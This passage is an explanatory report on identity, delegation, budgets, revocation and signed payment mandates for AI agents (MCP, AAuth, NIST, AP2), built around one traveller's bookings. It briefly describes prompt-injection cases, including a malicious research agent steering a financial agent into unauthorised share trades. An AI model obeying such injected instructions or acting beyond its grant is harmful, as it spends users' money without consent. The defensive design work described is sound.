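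Requesting more scopes only when necessary applies least privilege well at the start of a task, but less well later on. Each new request also includes the scopes the client asked for before, so that the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. The flow has no step for giving up `flights:book` once Ana has her ticket. The first request can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's description. That list is supposed to cover only basic functions, but the server's developer decides how long it is.

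### What MCP leaves open

Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server can offer its tools to anyone who connects and still conform to the protocol. Open access is reasonable for a weather forecast but dangerous for a mailbox, and developers decide whether to require authorisation.

The OAuth flow also applies only to servers that a client reaches over the web. Many MCP servers are small programs on the user's computer that exchange text directly with the agent's software. Under the specification, these local servers should not use the OAuth flow and should instead take their credentials "from the environment", meaning the settings that a program receives when it starts. The credential is often a permanent key that the user or a developer pasted in. Ana sees no consent page for this key, and it may give access to everything in her account.

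NIST objects to permanent keys because they don't identify the caller and often give access to everything a service offers. A local agent may also run under the user's account on the computer, in which case it again impersonates the user. NIST recommends confining such agents to a sandbox or a hardened harness (the software that runs the model and its tools).

Even over the web, MCP clients send their tokens as bearer tokens. Tying a token to one server stops a thief from using it at other servers, but not at that one. NIST points to DPoP, the sender-constraining standard described earlier, as a remedy for many such thefts.

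The core specification also doesn't require an `act` field. It leaves how the authorisation server works to others, so a travel site can follow every rule and still log only Ana's name and the client ID of a popular product.

Scopes are the most obvious limitation for Ana. She wants to allow one ticket to Lisbon for at most €350, but a scope such as `flights:book` covers every flight at every price. MCP lets a server consider a call's arguments when it decides which scopes to require, so the travel site could require a special scope for expensive tickets. But its developers would have to define a scope for each distinction in advance, and they can't know that Ana's limit is €350.

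NIST mentions an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which replaces the label with a structured description. Ana's might look like this:

```
type:         flight_purchase
destination:  Lisbon
max_price:    350 EUR
tickets:      1
```

The authorisation server can show her these details on the consent page, and the token can carry them to the service that sells the ticket. The travel site still has to define what a `flight_purchase` is and enforce the price. Agents that deal with many sites would benefit only if the sites agreed on definitions.

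### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Engineers disagree about whether to keep adding to OAuth. Three proposals were under discussion around IETF 127, the IETF's November 2026 meeting. Two of them are called AAuth, although they were developed independently.

The first AAuth comes from Dick Hardt of the company Hellō, who also edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), the April version of Hardt's draft, argues that OAuth solved the password problem of its time but was not designed for the uses that have appeared since. An earlier version, *Agent Auth Protocol* (2026), presents a new design in which the agent signs every request with its own key, removing the need for bearer tokens and shared secrets. A service can verify the agent's identity alongside the user's, and the agent can verify that the service is genuine, which would protect Ana from the fake travel site.

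Hardt's design also lets a service ask for no more identification than it needs. A site can ask an agent only to identify itself if the aim is to prevent abuse, while a site that sells tickets can require full authorisation. Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026, revised in August) defines four modes of access. In the simplest, the service needs only the agent's identity. In the second, the agent and the service settle access between themselves. The other two involve a third or a fourth party. Ana's assistant could use the simplest mode to look up flight times and a stricter one to buy a ticket.

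This is the strongest argument for replacing the original design, and MCP provides some support for it. MCP's rules for connecting an agent to an unfamiliar server draw on ten separate specifications, including ones for describing the server, finding the authorisation server, naming the intended recipient and preventing mix-ups. Each repairs or extends part of the original design. A developer who leaves one out may not notice, because the connection will still work.

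The second *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) stays within OAuth and addresses a narrower problem. It covers agents that people reach by telephone or text message. A caller has no browser window in which to log in and approve scopes, so the usual OAuth steps can't take place. The draft adds a way to obtain a token in which the agent collects identifying personal information during the conversation. A company with a working OAuth system could add this method without changing its services, and could then serve customers who will never use a consent page.

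But personal information is weak proof of identity, because a relative or a data thief may know Ana's birth date and address as well as she does. The approach also relies on a language model to collect the evidence, and the model can mishear a detail or supply one that the caller never gave. An authorisation server that accepts such evidence should therefore issue narrower permissions than it would after a normal login.

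The third proposal is AIMS, the AI Identity Management System. It comes from the IETF working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), which deals with how running programs identify themselves to one another across systems. AIMS is closer to an architecture than to a new protocol. The case for it is that SPIFFE can already identify a running program, OAuth can convey a user's permission and DPoP can bind a token to a key, but developers lack an agreed way to combine them for an agent. Companies that already use these standards would have the least to change.

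| Proposal | Approach | Status after IETF 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt's AAuth | A new protocol based on signed requests | An individual's draft, now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect |
| Rosenberg and White's AAuth | A new way to obtain an OAuth token | An individual's draft, last revised in October 2025 and listed as expired by the IETF |
| AIMS | An architecture for agent identity | A draft in the WIMSE working group |

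None of the three approaches is a finished standard. Rosenberg and White's Internet-Draft has expired. Internet-Drafts lapse after six months unless renewed, so this doesn't mean that anyone rejected the idea, and Flanagan still discusses it as one of the competing approaches. But it has no working group behind it, which makes it the least likely of the three to spread soon.

The strongest argument for extending OAuth is practical. South and colleagues point out that OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting who may accept them. A new protocol would have to reproduce this, and even a better design would not help Ana until her airline and her calendar provider both adopted it. A new protocol makes more sense for a site with little to preserve, such as a small one that has never issued a token and wants to know which agents are visiting.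 The two approaches could coexist for years, with OAuth protecting existing accounts and signed requests identifying agents elsewhere.

### NIST's design tenets

In February 2026, NIST asked industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how organisations should identify agents and what information an agent's identity should include. The answers informed the August post, which recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. It also recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only the intended service will accept. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October and moved from criticising current habits to principles for designing these systems.

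In the dispute over OAuth, NIST mostly sides with those who want to extend it. Its August post treats OAuth, SPIFFE and related standards as the foundation for agent identity, while accepting that they will have to evolve. Several readers objected in the comments that correctly identifying an agent doesn't establish that it has the authority to take a particular action. NIST also warns in the post that moving to modern protocols doesn't automatically fix overly broad access.

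The project is narrower than its title suggests. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it does not aim to identify external agents from untrusted sources, though later work may. A company that follows NIST's advice will therefore know more about its own agents, but the travel site will get less help identifying Ana's. According to the August post, the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials for agents that are bound to a user's identity. That work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. This seems right, because Ana can type a password into a chat window in a few seconds.

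### The privacy cost of being recognised

Information that helps a platform recognise an agent can also help someone track its user. In OpenID Connect, services generally rely on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. If they contact the provider each time Ana's assistant arrives, it can record which services the assistant visits. A person might log in to a handful of services in a day, while an agent comparing hotels could visit a hundred in a few minutes, so this record could reveal far more than a list of Ana's own logins.

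South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials as an alternative or an addition. An issuer signs facts about Ana or her assistant. The assistant stores the signed facts and presents them directly to services, which can check the signature without contacting the issuer. With selective disclosure, the assistant can reveal only the facts a service needs. For example, a hotel could learn that the assistant is allowed to reserve a room for an adult without learning Ana's address or date of birth.

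Revocation makes this harder, because a service checking whether Ana has withdrawn a credential may have to ask someone else, which reveals that her assistant is using the service. Verifiable credentials also lack much of the tested software that OpenID Connect has. South and colleagues therefore expect combinations to be the most practical, such as an ordinary agent ID token with a verifiable credential inside it.

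Services could also match their records to track a user across them. OpenID Connect lets a provider use a different identifier for Ana at each service, so that the airline and the hotel can't use it to match their records. A token that also names her assistant can undo this protection. If both services see "assistant-77" and only Ana uses that assistant, they can tell that the two customers are the same person. They can also tell from the assistant's public key if the assistant signs its requests to both services with the same key. To keep its user's activities separate, an agent therefore also needs a different name and key for each service.

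Separate credentials for work and private life would also make it harder to connect Ana's employer with her medical appointments. South and colleagues propose them for another reason, which is to let a service refuse when an assistant uses information from office documents to fill in a personal form. The optional goal summary in the delegation token, however, can reveal private information. "Book a flight to Lisbon" is harmless, but "book a flight that gets Ana back before her appointment at the clinic" discloses the appointment to the airline, which has no reason to know about it.

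Requirements to identify the person behind an agent can also spread to places where people used to be anonymous. South and colleagues see a benefit in online spaces that admit agents only if they are linked to verified people, since this would keep out large numbers of fake participants. But someone who can read a public web page anonymously might then have to identify themselves to send an assistant to the same page. Hardt's graded modes reduce this problem if sites choose the least demanding mode that works for them, but sites have little incentive to do so when personal data is valuable.

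Privacy conflicts with the control of abuse. If an agent uses a new name and key on every visit, a site can't recognise it after banning it. The operator could vouch for its agents without naming their users, and trace the one responsible when a site complains. Sites would then learn less about Ana, but the operator would know every site her assistant had visited.

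## Passing authority from agent to agent, and taking it back

Even if a travel site recognises Ana's assistant, the hotel booking may come from a different agent. So far, the assistant has let a sub-agent search for hotels but not pay for them. Suppose it now lets this hotel agent book a room in Lisbon for at most €400, but not delegate the job further. The site has to check that the booking traces back to Ana and stays within the limits she and the assistant set. Ana also needs a way to withdraw the hotel agent's authority if her plans change.

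### One chain, token by token

Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a token format for chains like this one. An authorisation server issues the first token after Ana approves the trip. The assistant then makes the second token without contacting the server. In simplified form, they contain:

```
                 Token 1                  Token 2
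signed by        authorisation server     assistant
held by          assistant                hotel agent
depth            0                        1
maximum depth    3                        1
expires          10 June, 09:00           9 June, 18:00
parent           none                     hash of token 1
book_flight      price ≤ 350              (absent)
book_room        city: any                city: Lisbon
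                 price ≤ 900              price ≤ 400
```

Each token contains the public key of the agent that holds it. To book a room, the hotel agent sends both tokens and uses its private key to sign the tool's name and arguments. The site then checks that:

1. an authorisation server it trusts signed token 1
2. the holder of token 1 signed token 2
3. the depth rises by exactly one and stays within both maximums
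4. token 2 expires no later than token 1
5. token 2 adds no tools and loosens no limits
6. the hash in token 2 matches token 1
7. the holder of token 2 signed the request, and the booking is within its limits.

Token 2 has reached its maximum depth, so the hotel agent can't create a valid third token. But no token format can prevent the agent from taking instructions from another agent and signing the booking itself.

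The assistant might also be planning a July trip for Ana under a similar token. Without the hash, someone could then present token 2 with the July token, and the booking might pass every other check but appear to belong to the July trip.

Once a token in this format lists the arguments for a tool, a call may not include any others, and a narrower token must list exactly the same ones. So the assistant couldn't add a rule about breakfast unless token 1 already listed breakfast as an argument. Whoever writes the first token has to anticipate which arguments later agents will want to restrict.

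### Nested actor fields

In ordinary OAuth, the assistant can't make the second token itself. It sends its own token to the authorisation server and gets back one for the hotel agent. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard known as RFC 8693, lets the server record the chain by nesting one `act` field inside another:

```
sub:      ana-4821
act:      { sub: hotel-agent-12,
            act: { sub: assistant-77 } }
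scope:    rooms:book
expires:  9 June, 18:00
```

The outer `act` field identifies the hotel agent, which is now using Ana's authority, and the inner one identifies the assistant, which used it earlier. In a longer chain, the innermost field identifies the earliest agent.

Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". If the travel site has banned assistant-77, it can log the assistant's involvement but can't refuse the hotel agent's booking because of it. It has to rely on the authorisation server not to exchange tokens for a banned assistant.

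The rule makes sense because the inner field proves little. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the server writes the whole chain without independent proof from the agents named in it. The `act` field also covers only identity, not the limits that applied at each step. The token can include the €400 limit elsewhere, but the site can't check whether the assistant had the authority to grant it.

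A separate field, `may_act`, is meant to affect access. If Ana's token lists the hotel agent in this field, the authorisation server can check that the agent is an approved recipient before issuing the new token.

### What the 2026 drafts would prove

Several drafts submitted to the IETF would give services stronger evidence about a delegation chain. Any of them could change or lapse.

Liu and colleagues' draft adds a list of delegation records to the token. Each record identifies the giver and the receiver, includes the time and the authorisation server's signature, and can also contain the limits the giver set. The draft recommends that the giver sign the record too, so that a dishonest server can't invent a delegation and the giver can't later deny one. The server can ask Ana before approving a new agent or a risky operation. The draft covers only straight chains, not two branches that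 meet at the same agent.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and checking the sequence of agents as one token replaces another. Some profiles disclose the full sequence. Others disclose only part of it, so Ana's assistant could keep a hotel from learning which other agents worked on her trip.

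| Draft | What a service could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Who delegated to whom and when, and whether the giver confirmed it | Chains that branch and rejoin |
| Prasad and colleagues | Whether the path of agents is continuous | Whether each agent narrowed the authority it passed on |
| Niyikiza | Whether the last token allows anything the first did not | Which person or company controls each key |

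The Liu draft expires on 8 December 2026 and the other two on 17 December, unless they are renewed. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing, according to its official status page. IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain*, which compares each child token with its parent, is intended to converge with Niyikiza's draft.

The three approaches could work together, but none shows why an agent delegated something. If malicious instructions in an email cause the assistant to hire an attacker's hotel agent, the assistant's signature is still genuine and the path is still continuous. *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem*, a blog post by WorkOS, which sells login software, describes a related demonstration by the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Over several turns of conversation, a malicious research agent steered a financial agent into making unauthorised share trades.

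### Why a chain of valid tokens can overspend

Token 2 limits the price of each room but not the number of rooms. Niyikiza's format doesn't restrict how often an agent uses a permitted action, so the hotel agent could book ten rooms at €400 each. For the same reason, two sub-agents could spend €1,800 between them if the assistant passes its full €900 limit to each.

To cap the total, let B be the root budget and S the amount that all the agents have spent so far. Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the unspent amounts that the assistant has set aside for its sub-agents. The following must hold at all times:

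S + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B

In the worst case, every sub-agent spends its full allocation and total spending equals the left side, so the condition is enough to keep spending within B. The condition is also necessary if sub-agents can spend their allocations without asking again. In the example with two sub-agents, the left side would be 0 + 900 + 900, so the system has to refuse the second allocation.

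For Ana's €900, the accounts might look like this:

| Event | Spent | Set aside | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the trip | €0 | €0 | €900 |
| The assistant sets aside €400 for the hotel agent | €0 | €400 | €500 |
| The assistant buys a flight for €330 | €330 | €400 | €170 |
| A taxi agent asks for €200, and the system refuses | €330 | €400 | €170 |
| The hotel agent books a room for €310 and returns €90 | €640 | €0 | €260 |
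| The assistant pays €40 for the poster collection | €680 | €0 | €220 |

Sub-agents can have sub-agents of their own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies the same rule at every level: an agent's own costs plus its children's budgets must not exceed its budget. The proof works upwards from the agents with no children, which can spend at most their own budgets. If each child's branch stays within that child's budget, the rule keeps the parent's branch within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the root shows that the whole tree stays within B.

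A signed token can't enforce this alone, because its contents don't change when another agent spends money. The agents need a shared ledger that checks the available amount and updates it in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could both see €170 available before either took €150, and the ledger would approve a total of €300.

### Lost replies and lost connections

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that even a correct ledger can fail when a message is lost. Suppose the hotel agent tries to pay €400 for a room and receives no reply. If the ledger records the payment as failed and frees the €400, the assistant can spend it elsewhere. The hotel might then complete the original payment, and Ana would have paid for both the room and the other purchase.

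Their solution is to keep the money blocked while the outcome is uncertain. The ledger divides the budget into six parts:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while it moves between agents, reserved before a payment request goes out, and quarantined once the payment may have happened. It becomes committed when the ledger receives authenticated proof of payment. It becomes available again only when there is proof that the payment didn't and won't happen. If nobody can ever establish the outcome, the ledger permanently writes the money off as forfeited. A lost reply could therefore make €400 of Ana's budget unusable, but it couldn't cause overspending.

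Sub-agents that share a budget may overspend it if they lose their connection. Suppose €100 is left when two of them lose contact with each other and with the ledger, so neither can tell whether the other has spent it. If both are allowed to spend it, they could spend €200 in total, but if neither is, the money can't be used until the connection returns. Zhu and Wang prove that agents can keep spending safely while disconnected only if each has received its own exclusive share in advance. With separate shares, though, one agent may run out of money while another has some to spare.

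Zhu and Wang checked a limited model of the protocol by computer and ran two programs that shared a database and crashed at chosen moments. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, and their checks caught a deliberately faulty version that freed money after a timeout. The tests didn't involve live agents or real payment services. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that follows the protocol.

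AgentCap, whose budgets count calls rather than euros, solves only part of this problem. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require only that a child's budget be no larger than its parent's. They state no rule for the children's combined budgets, so a supervisor with a token for one payment could give two workers one payment each. The gateway could prevent a second payment by charging both workers' calls to the supervisor's token, but the paper doesn't describe this.

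### Eight requirements for delegation

Dantuluri and Sundi, the VotalAI employees who proposed the untrusted-model test, also set out eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate. They compared four frameworks against these, using the default settings. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of them, although none of the three claims to be an authorisation system. MCP did better:

| Requirement | MCP |
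|---|---|
| Every step traces back to a person's grant | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No |
| A stolen token is useless to the thief | Partly |
| Tokens are short-lived | Yes |
| Keys and secrets change automatically | Partly |
| Revocation reaches the points of enforcement promptly | Partly |
| Complete records show any tampering | No |
| Access decisions are made outside the model | Partly |

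The evidence for these ratings varies in strength. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. A second table in their paper rates what standards can provide, and it contradicts the ratings above for MCP on key changes, revocation and records, so those three ratings depend heavily on judgement.

The broker, about 160 lines of code, cut a compromised sub-agent's reach from 8,100 actions to an average of 1.5, largely because each sub-agent had a token for only one or two actions. Adding another 8,100 actions to the environment would double the apparent improvement without making the broker any safer.

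Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the environment, and put more weight on the finding that the broker limits a sub-agent to its task however large the environment is. The experiment didn't test whether someone can choose the right one or two actions for a real task, or whether an agent with so little access can finish it. Dantuluri and Sundi haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or released its code.

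### Chains that cross organisations

If one company runs both the assistant and the hotel agent, a single authorisation server can issue all their tokens. If different companies run them, each company has its own server and its own names for agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that OAuth works well for agents within one organisation but may fall short when they work across organisations or while the user is away.

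One remedy is for the assistant's server to issue a signed grant, which the hotel company's server checks and exchanges for a local token. Liu and colleagues would put their delegation records in that grant so that the hotel's server could trace how Ana's authority reached the agent. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) instead proposes sending the delegation chain with each web request. The receiving service checks every link and rejects the chain if any link widens the scope or extends the expiry time. Either way, the hotel company has to decide whether to trust the company at the start of the chain.

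Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, present a system that uses a central directory, called the Provider, to connect agents belonging to different users. Their work appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2026. Suppose Ana's assistant wants to contact an agent that a hotel manager has registered:

1. When registering the hotel agent, the manager gives the Provider a supply of one-time keys and a policy listing which agents may contact it.
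2. Ana's assistant asks the Provider for access. If the policy allows it, the Provider sends one of the keys and the hotel agent's address.
3. The assistant presents the key to the hotel agent, which issues a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The two agents then communicate directly, and the assistant attaches the token to each request.

The policy can set a different number of keys for each visitor, and the most specific rule applies. In one example, all agents from a company can have 25 keys, but one employee's calendar agent can have only 15. The token also works only with the assistant's key. If a hijacked assistant copies itself along with its keys, the copies share the original request limit, because the hotel agent counts the requests.

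Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. Seven failed, including using another agent's token and trying to register without a person. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token could communicate until the token expired or reached its limit. SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that otherwise took at least 28 seconds, even with the agents and the Provider on different continents.

SAGA controls which agents may talk to each other, but its tokens don't list permitted purchases, so the hotel agent would still need separate evidence of Ana's €400 limit. Both users also have to register with the same Provider, which can observe who contacts whom. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several Providers, but nobody has yet designed the protocol to link them.

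### Expiry, lists and online checks

Ana cancels the trip at noon on 9 June. Whether the hotel agent can still book a room depends on how the cancellation reaches the travel site.

The simplest way to take back authority is to let the token expire, which requires no communication. Niyikiza's draft relies on expiry and leaves the revocation of individual tokens to other systems. It recommends that the first token last no longer than the task, and that the final token last only as long as a single tool call is expected to take. The draft warns that a 24-hour token gives its holder 24 hours of authority, however narrow its permissions.

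With a revocation list, the issuer publishes the identifiers of cancelled tokens, and services download the list at regular intervals. A cancelled token keeps working at a service until that service next downloads the list. With an online check, the service checks the token with the issuer every time an agent uses it. Cancellation takes effect fastest with this method, but no agent can act while the issuer is unreachable unless the service skips the check.

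Suppose the hotel agent has a 24-hour token issued at 09:00 that morning. If the site relies on expiry alone, the agent can keep booking for another 21 hours. With a five-minute token issued at 11:58, it would have three minutes left. The general limits are:

| How the site learns of the cancellation | 5-minute token | 24-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 24 hours |
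| A revocation list downloaded every 10 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| An online check at every use | No further use once the issuer records it | No further use once the issuer records it |

The five-minute limit holds only if the issuer stops renewing the token as soon as Ana cancels. The agent also has to renew the token 288 times a day, so its work is interrupted if the issuer is down for more than five minutes.

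Short expiry times protect slow tasks better than they protect payments, because an agent can spend €400 in less than five minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), which simulates revocation among agents, therefore limits the number of actions as well as the time. In one scenario, an agent performs 100 actions per unit of time. A permission lasting 60 units would allow up to 6,000 actions, while a limit of 50 actions would be used up in half a unit. Short-lived tokens are enough for Ana's hotel searches, but her payments justify an online check.

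### Revoking a whole chain

Cancelling the assistant's token should also disable the hotel agent's token, which is called cascading revocation. This is simple when the hotel agent presents the whole chain of tokens, as in AgentCap, because the site can check whether any of them has been cancelled. In ordinary token exchange, the hotel agent presents only its own token, so the authorisation server has to keep track of which tokens came from which. IETF's draft *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (July 2026) includes real-time cascading revocation.

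*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another design, in which an agent's credentials expire unless its parent agent regularly proves that it is still running. If the assistant stops sending this proof, the hotel agent loses its authority after a limited time, even if no cancellation message reaches it. However, a brief network failure can also block the proof and stop legitimate work.

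Cancelling everything below the assistant can go too far. Suppose the hotel agent is also booking a room for Ana's colleague, under a separate grant. *VERA* (2026) proposes removing an agent's authority only if every path to it runs through the cancelled delegation. If G is the graph of all delegations and e is the cancelled one, the agents to revoke are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that could trace their authority to a valid source before the cancellation but can't afterwards. The hotel agent would keep working for the colleague, but it must not use the colleague's authority to finish Ana's booking. The site therefore has to check whether the agent has any valid grant and which grant each request relies on.

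A revocation also takes time to travel down a chain. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* simulates a compromised payment agent in a three-level chain with network delays. In the simulation, some operations still went through while the revocation spread.

### Queued work and completed actions

Even an instant cancellation may come too late to stop work that a service has already accepted. Suppose the hotel agent submitted a booking at 11:59 and the hotel put it in a queue. The hotel may not check the token again when it processes the booking at 12:10. DelegateGuard blocks late messages from a cancelled sub-agent because it checks every proposed action, but it can't control another company's queue.

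Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that a task has stopped can mislead:

| What Ana sees | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The assistant confirms the cancellation | Sub-agents and queued jobs finish their work |
| The hotel agent's program has stopped | Another service completes a job it received earlier |
| The issuer has revoked the token | A service completes work it has already accepted, or an agent uses a credential derived from the token |

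In the proposed remedy, the issuer first stops granting new authority under Ana's cancelled request. Each service that can make a booking or payment then installs a fence, a check that refuses anything still relying on the old request. The fence has to apply when the hotel confirms the room, because a check when the request first arrives can't stop a job already in the queue. The services also account for everything they accepted before their fences were in place and for any messages in transit between them. If some of this information is missing, the system reports the result as uncertain instead of assuming after a timeout that the work has stopped.

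In Zhu and Wang's scripted tests, late actions got through when the system only sent cancellation messages or only stopped new grants. A fence blocked them, even after a restart. The tests used no outside services, and real ones may not support a fence. If a hotel offers no way to check or block a queued booking, Ana can't be sure the booking won't go through.

The €400 of her budget set aside for the hotel agent should therefore stay blocked until the ledger records whether the 11:59 booking succeeded. Releasing it at noon would recreate the double payment caused by a lost reply.

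*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out a procedure for revoking delegated authority. The system stops new work, cancels what it can, and reports any agents it can't reach. It then records which actions finished before the cancellation and what risks remain, and it alerts a person if revocation takes longer than promised.

Revocation doesn't undo completed actions. If the hotel confirmed the room at 11:55, Ana still has a booking and may have to pay for it under the hotel's terms. The assistant can't ask for a refund if she has just revoked all its authority. It would be better to give the assistant a separate permission, lasting a few days longer than the rest, to cancel bookings made for this trip but not make new ones.

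## Signed mandates for spending money

When Ana's assistant buys a flight, the travel site and her bank both need evidence that she wanted it, but she gave her instructions only to the assistant. A mandate, a signed statement of what a person authorised an agent to do, can provide that evidence. Anyone who trusts the signing key can check the mandate, including a bank employee investigating a complaint three months later.

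A capability, by contrast, is meant to give access. The macaroon for Ana's travel account lets its holder buy a flight, and the site doesn't need to know who added the €350 limit. The macaroon has no use after it expires, whereas a mandate stays useful after the purchase because it records what Ana agreed to. A mandate also doesn't have to give access to anything new. If Ana signs a statement approving a specific €310 ticket, a thief who copies it can't use it to buy a different ticket.

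The two overlap when Ana signs a set of limits instead of an exact purchase. Suppose her statement allows the holder of the assistant's key to buy one flight with her card for at most €350. The statement works as a capability because nobody can forge it and it permits a specific action on a named resource, her card. It is also sender-constrained, because a thief would need the assistant's key to use it. When the assistant chooses a ticket for €310, it narrows the range of possible purchases to one, as the attenuation rule requires.

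### The five roles in AP2

The most detailed public design for such mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, which has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. Earlier material refers to Intent, Cart and Payment Mandates.

AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model in the process as a potential attacker. They divide the work among five roles:

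| Role | What it does | In Ana's purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping Agent | Finds products, assembles the purchase and presents the mandates | Her assistant |
| Trusted Surface | Shows her the mandates and obtains her consent before anyone signs them | A wallet app on her phone |
| Merchant | Sets the price and fulfils the order | The travel site |
| Credential Provider | Holds her card details and releases a payment token | Her bank's digital wallet service |
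| Merchant Payment Processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | The travel site's payment company |

The card network and the bank that issued the card also take part. The merchant, the Credential Provider and the processor may use language models to communicate, but every check on a mandate must run in ordinary code. The Trusted Surface must not use a language model, because a hijacked model could show Ana one purchase and have her sign another.

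One company can fill several roles. For example, the company that makes the assistant could also provide the approval screen, as long as the screen runs separately from the model.

That choice affects whose signature is on the mandate. In one arrangement, an issuer such as Ana's bank puts a credential on her phone, and the wallet app uses its key to sign after she approves. Merchants then need to trust the issuer but don't need a relationship with the maker of every assistant. In the other arrangement, the assistant's maker signs with its own key after showing her the screen. This is simpler to set up, but the signature proves only that the maker vouches for her approval. If the maker let its model use the signing key, the model could produce valid mandates that Ana had never seen.

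### What the two mandates contain

After the assistant chooses a flight, the travel site creates a checkout, which is a signed record of the items and the price. The Checkout Mandate refers to this record and goes to the travel site. The Payment Mandate contains the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the Credential Provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both mandates include the same hash of the checkout, so a thief can't attach Ana's payment approval to someone else's purchase.

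The division also protects her privacy. The wallet service learns that she is paying the travel site €310, but not where she is flying. It receives the hash, and could work out the itinerary by hashing likely checkouts until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires the checkout to contain unpredictable data, which can come from the travel site's signature.

Each mandate can be closed or open. A closed mandate covers one specific purchase. An open mandate contains limits on a future purchase, along with the public key of the agent that may make it. The merchant and the payment companies always receive closed mandates. If Ana didn't approve the exact purchase herself, they receive the open mandates too.

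### Ana approves the exact purchase

In the mode that AP2 calls human present, Ana sees the final purchase before the assistant pays:

1. The assistant finds a flight for €310, and the travel site sends back a signed checkout.
2. The assistant prepares closed Checkout and Payment Mandates and sends them to the wallet app.
3. The app shows Ana the flight, the price and the card. She approves with her fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates.
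4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet service, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the travel site. The site compares the mandate with its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment company checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.

The travel site and the payment company then return signed receipts. If the assistant changed the flight or the price after step 3, the mandates would no longer match Ana's signature or the travel site's checkout.

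Mandates may add little security in this mode. According to AP2's documentation, an ordinary online checkout can often replace the mode, with the merchant communicating directly with the Trusted Surface. Ana would then approve the purchase on a page that the assistant doesn't control, as she does today. Mandates would mainly add a portable record of what she approved. The mode will probably still matter, because many people want to make the final decision themselves. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise payments.

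### Ana signs limits and leaves

Suppose Ana is about to board a train and wants the assistant to buy the ticket when the price drops. In the human-not-present mode, the assistant drafts two open mandates, and the wallet app shows them to her and signs them once she approves. In simplified form, they are:

```
Open Checkout Mandate           Open Payment Mandate

signed by:  Ana's wallet app    signed by:  Ana's wallet app
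agent key:  assistant's         agent key:  assistant's
merchant:   travel site         payee:      travel site
items:      one of flights      amount:     at most 350 EUR
            A, B or C           card:       ending 4242
expires:    10 June, 09:00      linked to:  open Checkout Mandate
                                expires:    10 June, 09:00
```

Three hours later, flight B falls to €310. The assistant requests a checkout from the travel site and closes both mandates with its own key:

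```
Closed Checkout Mandate         Closed Payment Mandate

signed by:  assistant           signed by:  assistant
checkout:   flight B, 310 EUR   amount:     310 EUR
hash:       7f3a...             payee:      travel site
                                card:       ending 4242
                                checkout:   7f3a...
```

The rest works as before, except that the assistant sends the open and closed mandates together so the verifiers can trace the €310 purchase back to the limits Ana signed. If flight B cost €360, the assistant could still sign a closed mandate for that amount, but the wallet service would reject it.

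The assistant can reveal some limits and withhold others because the mandates use SD-JWT, a format that replaces chosen entries with hashes and lets the holder reveal them one by one. The travel site can therefore confirm that flight B is on Ana's list without learning that she would also have accepted A or C.

The built-in limits are less flexible than Ana's request. The Checkout Mandate restricts what the agent buys by listing the identifiers of acceptable items and the quantity of each. If the airline adds a cheaper flight D after Ana signs, the assistant can't buy it, even if it would suit her better. None of the built-in limits can express "any return flight to Lisbon that arrives before the conference". One of the documentation's examples, a request for two concert tickets "close to the main stage", would have the same problem if the seat numbers weren't known in advance.

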